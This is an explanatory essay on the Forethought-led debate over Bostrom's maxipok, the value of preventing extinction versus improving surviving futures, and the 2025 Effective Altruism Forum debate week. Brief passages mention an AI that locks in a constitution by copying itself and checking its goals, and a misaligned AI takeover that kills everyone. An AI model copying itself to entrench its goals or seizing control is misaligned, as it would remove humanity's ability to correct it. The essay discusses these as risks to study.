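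Forethought uses a hypothetical choice about world government to show how this can fail. In it, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If surviving without the world government has a value of 1, then P_b = 0.99, P_x = 1, K_b = 1 and K_x = 0.95.

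| Effect of the world government | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 1 | 0.01 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (0.95 − 1) | −0.05 |
| Total | | −0.04 |

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, even though doing so lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95. On a linear view where 1 is the best feasible future, this drop is as bad as losing 800 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

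The example assumes that the loss is permanent and the danger is temporary. If the authoritarian period lasted only a thousandth of civilisation's history, the loss would be 0.005 per cent, and the world government would clearly be worth having. If the risk of extinction would otherwise return every century, the chance of surviving six centuries would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent. A world government that removed the risk for good would then be better, even if it caused a permanent loss of 5 per cent.

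The case also shows that maxipok needs a stronger assumption than it first appears to. Forethought's threshold for a near-best future is 90 per cent of the value of the best, so a future worth 95 per cent qualifies. The world government could therefore do more harm than good even if every decent civilisation ended up near-best. Maxipok gives the right answer here only if near-best futures differ in value by less than the 1 per cent risk that the government removes.

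The formula has a gap that matters for tyrants. It gives every existential catastrophe the same value, although some would be far worse than others. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a permanent regime of torture worth −10, and someone could make sure that if this regime arose, it would collapse and leave an empty cosmos. That would add 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the expected value of the future, ten times as much as the world government gains by preventing extinction. But both terms of the formula would be zero, because the chance of catastrophe and the value of the futures without one would stay the same. A third term can fill the gap:

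(1 − P_x)(C_x − C_b),

where C_x and C_b are the expected values of the future if there is a catastrophe, with and without the action. The first term then becomes (P_x − P_b)(K_b − C_b), because preventing a catastrophe gains more when the catastrophe would be worse than emptiness.

### Does one counterexample matter?

In a passage quoted by Tremlett (2025) in *Announcing*, Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb and added that there are moral aims besides preventing disaster. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Forethought attacks a much stricter version, which requires that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also about as close to the best at preventing catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least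 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

The world government case refutes the strict version. But showing that people should stop using maxipok would require a different rule that works better when real people follow it. Forethought suggests avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any lock-in that occurs. People could delay irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to other star systems or writing treaties that lapse unless renewed. They could also try to keep any one country or company from dominating advanced AI.

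These proposals are sensible, but the new rule is harder to apply. Rival governments can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing on anything else, but they would need some shared idea of a good future to tell a good lock-in from a bad one.

### Where the factor of 36 comes from

MacAskill's introduction to Forethought's *Better Futures* compares how much value we lose from each problem. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and that if we do, the future will be worth on average 10 per cent of the best feasible one. These figures are close to MacAskill's own estimates, and they give the future an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

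If someone eliminated the risk of a near-worthless future, expected value would rise by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If instead someone made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, it would rise by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. In general, if S is the chance of survival and F is the average value of a surviving future, the ratio is

[S × (1 − F)] ÷ [(1 − S) × F].

The two problems are equally large when F equals S. The table holds the chance of survival at 80 per cent and varies the value of surviving futures.

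| Average value of surviving futures | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from making surviving futures the best feasible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.88 | none |

The factor of 36 depends heavily on the assumption that surviving futures are worth 10 per cent of the best. That figure rests on Forethought's arguments that near-best futures are rare and that people are unlikely to aim for them. Someone with an easygoing view of value could reasonably put it at 90 per cent, which would make the risk to survival the larger problem by a factor of 2.25. If surviving futures were worth less than nothing on average, guaranteeing survival would make things worse.

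The factor also compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. The advantage is smaller for small improvements: adding one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth 0.001, while adding one to the value of surviving futures is worth 0.008, or eight times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk entirely. Survival work would still be better if the same effort could add more than eight times as many percentage points to the chance of survival as to the value of surviving futures.

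Forethought also cites Philip Trammell's argument that the worlds we save by preventing a catastrophe are likely to have worse futures than average, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly coordinated or badly governed. If such worlds were worth 5 per cent of the best future instead of 10, guaranteeing survival would gain only 0.01, and the factor would rise to 72.

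### What if surviving futures contain suffering?

*Better Futures* mostly leaves out futures worse than an empty cosmos. MacAskill accepts that preventing them could be the top priority on some moral views but, according to a Forethought footnote, tentatively favours work on making good futures better. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad, and thinks it is hard to find ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Allowing for moral uncertainty, he would give bad things like suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as good things like happiness.

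If suffering has more weight than happiness, a small bad share can cancel the 10 per cent that surviving futures are supposed to be worth. Suppose the average surviving future has a good share of 10 per cent and a bad share of 1 per cent, and that people use both with maximum efficiency. That future is worth 0.06 if suffering has four times the weight of happiness, and 0 if it has ten times the weight. At ten times the weight, guaranteeing survival adds no expected value, but halving the bad share raises the value of a surviving future to 0.05. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, this adds 0.04 to the expected value of the future, twice what eliminating the risk to survival adds on MacAskill's original figures.

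"Improving the future" therefore covers very different projects, such as helping a decent civilisation make better use of its galaxies and keeping a sadist from getting any. Both raise the value of futures in which civilisation survives, but the same person may be able to do much more about one than the other.

### Can anyone improve the distant future?

MacAskill thinks the best argument for focusing on survival is tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would achieve. Because of this argument, Forethought claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority, despite the factor of 36.

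Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has a lasting effect, whereas changes to values and institutions might fade. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mogensen asked whether the case for improving the future depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

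Lock-in could happen through AI that enforces a constitution. Forethought points out that such a system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and compare them to check that its goals hadn't changed. An earlier event could also have lasting effects by determining who is in charge when this becomes possible. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and might have advanced AI by the end.

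Someone who thinks that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade still shouldn't follow maxipok. They should only try to ensure that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Forethought notes that this would give them no reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI could continue such a civilisation after killing everyone.

Other things being equal, extra effort achieves more on a neglected problem. MacAskill argued in Tremlett's symposium that most people already want to avoid extinction. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million when it assesses safety measures. On that figure, Americans should be willing to spend more than $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend that much, but expects spending to grow as the dangers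 become more obvious. By contrast, hardly anyone cares whether people make the best use of other star systems. Tremlett objected that officials chose the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs, so we learn little by multiplying it by a whole population.

Wide support can also make work on extinction easier, since it brings allies and money. MacAskill thinks neglectedness matters more, partly because of what happened with AI risk. A decade earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to work on AI takeover, and MacAskill doubted that anyone could make progress. Since then, research and new organisations have made the problem much more tractable. This is a good reason to investigate ways of improving the future, but we probably remember the neglected fields that grew and forget the ones that made no progress.

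Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave a more extreme argument for improving the future. John expects a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001 per cent of the possible value by default, because people will use most of the cosmos for things they like rather than for whatever is best. On that estimate, raising the chance of making the best use of 1 per cent of the universe by one percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much as guaranteeing survival. But MacAskill pointed out that John would seemingly have to prefer a 0.1 per cent chance of a cosmos run on John's exact values, with extinction otherwise, to a cosmos run on MacAskill's. John said this could follow.

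John also offered a simpler example, in which the chance of extinction is 90 per cent and the best future is worth a thousand times as much as the default future in which we survive. John concluded that people should focus on preventing extinction only if they could make ten times as much progress on it as on improving the future. With these figures, the ratio used for MacAskill's comparison is 111, so the example supports improving the future more strongly than John thought. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI, replied that the best future would require us to control a superintelligence, and that nobody has shown that we can. If Colbourn is right that such a system will probably arrive within years and kill everyone, slower work on values and institutions won't have time to matter.

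John spends more on reducing extinction risk in practice, partly from a wish not to die young.

### The 2025 debate week

The symposium was part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users said how far they agreed that, "on the margin", "reducing the chance of our extinction" is a better aim than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Tremlett explained that "on the margin" meant where the next willing worker or donor would do the most good. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, and work on "increasing the value of futures" excluded anything that helped by preventing extinction.

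Under these definitions, it might not count as extinction if an AI killed everyone and then built its own civilisation, so much of the work on AI safety would count as improving the future. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1 per cent this century. MacAskill guessed that there was a 1 to 5 per cent chance that it would become unavoidable this century. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where voters explained their choices, William Kiely agreed fairly strongly with the statement but had deliberately ignored the definition.

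Voters chose a position on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. John voted 36 per cent disagreement, and another voter chose the position one step short of complete disagreement. The philosopher David Mathers wrote, "I genuinely have no idea."

Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they considered it more tractable. Some thought that improving the future was probably more important but much harder. Nick Laing argued that political and technological changes would make most attempts meaningless within twenty years, and asked for an attempt from twenty years earlier that still mattered. Tremlett also felt uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that there is one, because visions that seemed harmless a century ago would probably look bad today. Robi Rahman thought the most dangerous technologies would arrive soon, leaving plenty of time to improve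 the future afterwards, but noted that this reasoning fails if those technologies also determine which values survive.

Ozzie Gooen worried that improving the future can be a contest. If utilitarians gain 5 per cent more of the universe, other people lose 5 per cent, and they may respond by competing for it. The worry applies less to preventing torture, since almost everyone would be happy to see less of it.

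On the other side, some voters thought that few people were preparing for the decisions that advanced AI would require. Others doubted that survival would be good at all, often because of how people treat farmed animals and might treat digital minds. Michael St Jules saw no value in creating happy people for their own sake. On that view, preventing extinction benefits the billions of people alive now, while improving the future could benefit the far larger number who will exist if humanity survives.

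Ryan Greenblatt had trouble deciding where to draw the line between extinction and survival, and gave a rough ranking of futures instead. From best to worst, it ran:

1. an enlightened human society that shares Greenblatt's moral outlook
2. human control about as democratic as today's
3. a human dictator
4. human extinction that leaves other primates alive
5. the end of all life on Earth
6. takeover by a misaligned AI
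7. the end of all life on Earth with no aliens to use the galaxies
8. various futures full of suffering

In a comment on Tremlett's announcement, Greenblatt ranks an AI takeover below the end of life on Earth because the AI would keep out aliens who might share more of our values. Greenblatt ranks a human dictator above every kind of emptiness, but that depends on the dictator not creating one of the futures at the bottom of the ranking.

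### Work that serves both aims

Several people rejected the choice between the two aims. The forum user jackva thought few projects clearly help with one and not the other, and that debating the question in public would make participants seem out of touch. Another user suggested that preventing an AI takeover might be the most valuable work for both aims. The user compared a takeover to a serious car crash, which can kill you or make the rest of your life worse, so driving carefully reduces both dangers.

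MacAskill's proposal combines the two aims in a "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without having to know in advance what that future is. Forethought suggests that existential risk would be very low in such a society, that people with many moral views would flourish, and that they would make major decisions carefully while keeping many futures open. Tremlett pointed readers to an essay on "good reflective governance", which argues that a civilisation that governs itself thoughtfully could stay that way and eventually reach the best futures. If so, establishing such governance early might both protect humanity from catastrophe and raise the good share.

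This partly revives Bostrom's idea that decent civilisations drift towards the best, but the drift depends on institutions that people would have to build and defend. A ruler who controlled everything could still refuse to reflect, and a government that locked in the wrong procedure for reflection could be as hard to correct as a tyrant.

The choice between the aims still affects the value of some projects. In Tremlett's symposium, one participant suggested that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would look less valuable if preventing extinction mattered less. Work on the rights of digital minds would look more valuable, because it could determine how most future minds live, though it does little to keep humanity alive. Slowing the development of superintelligence could serve both aims by giving people more time to make it safe and decide who should control it.
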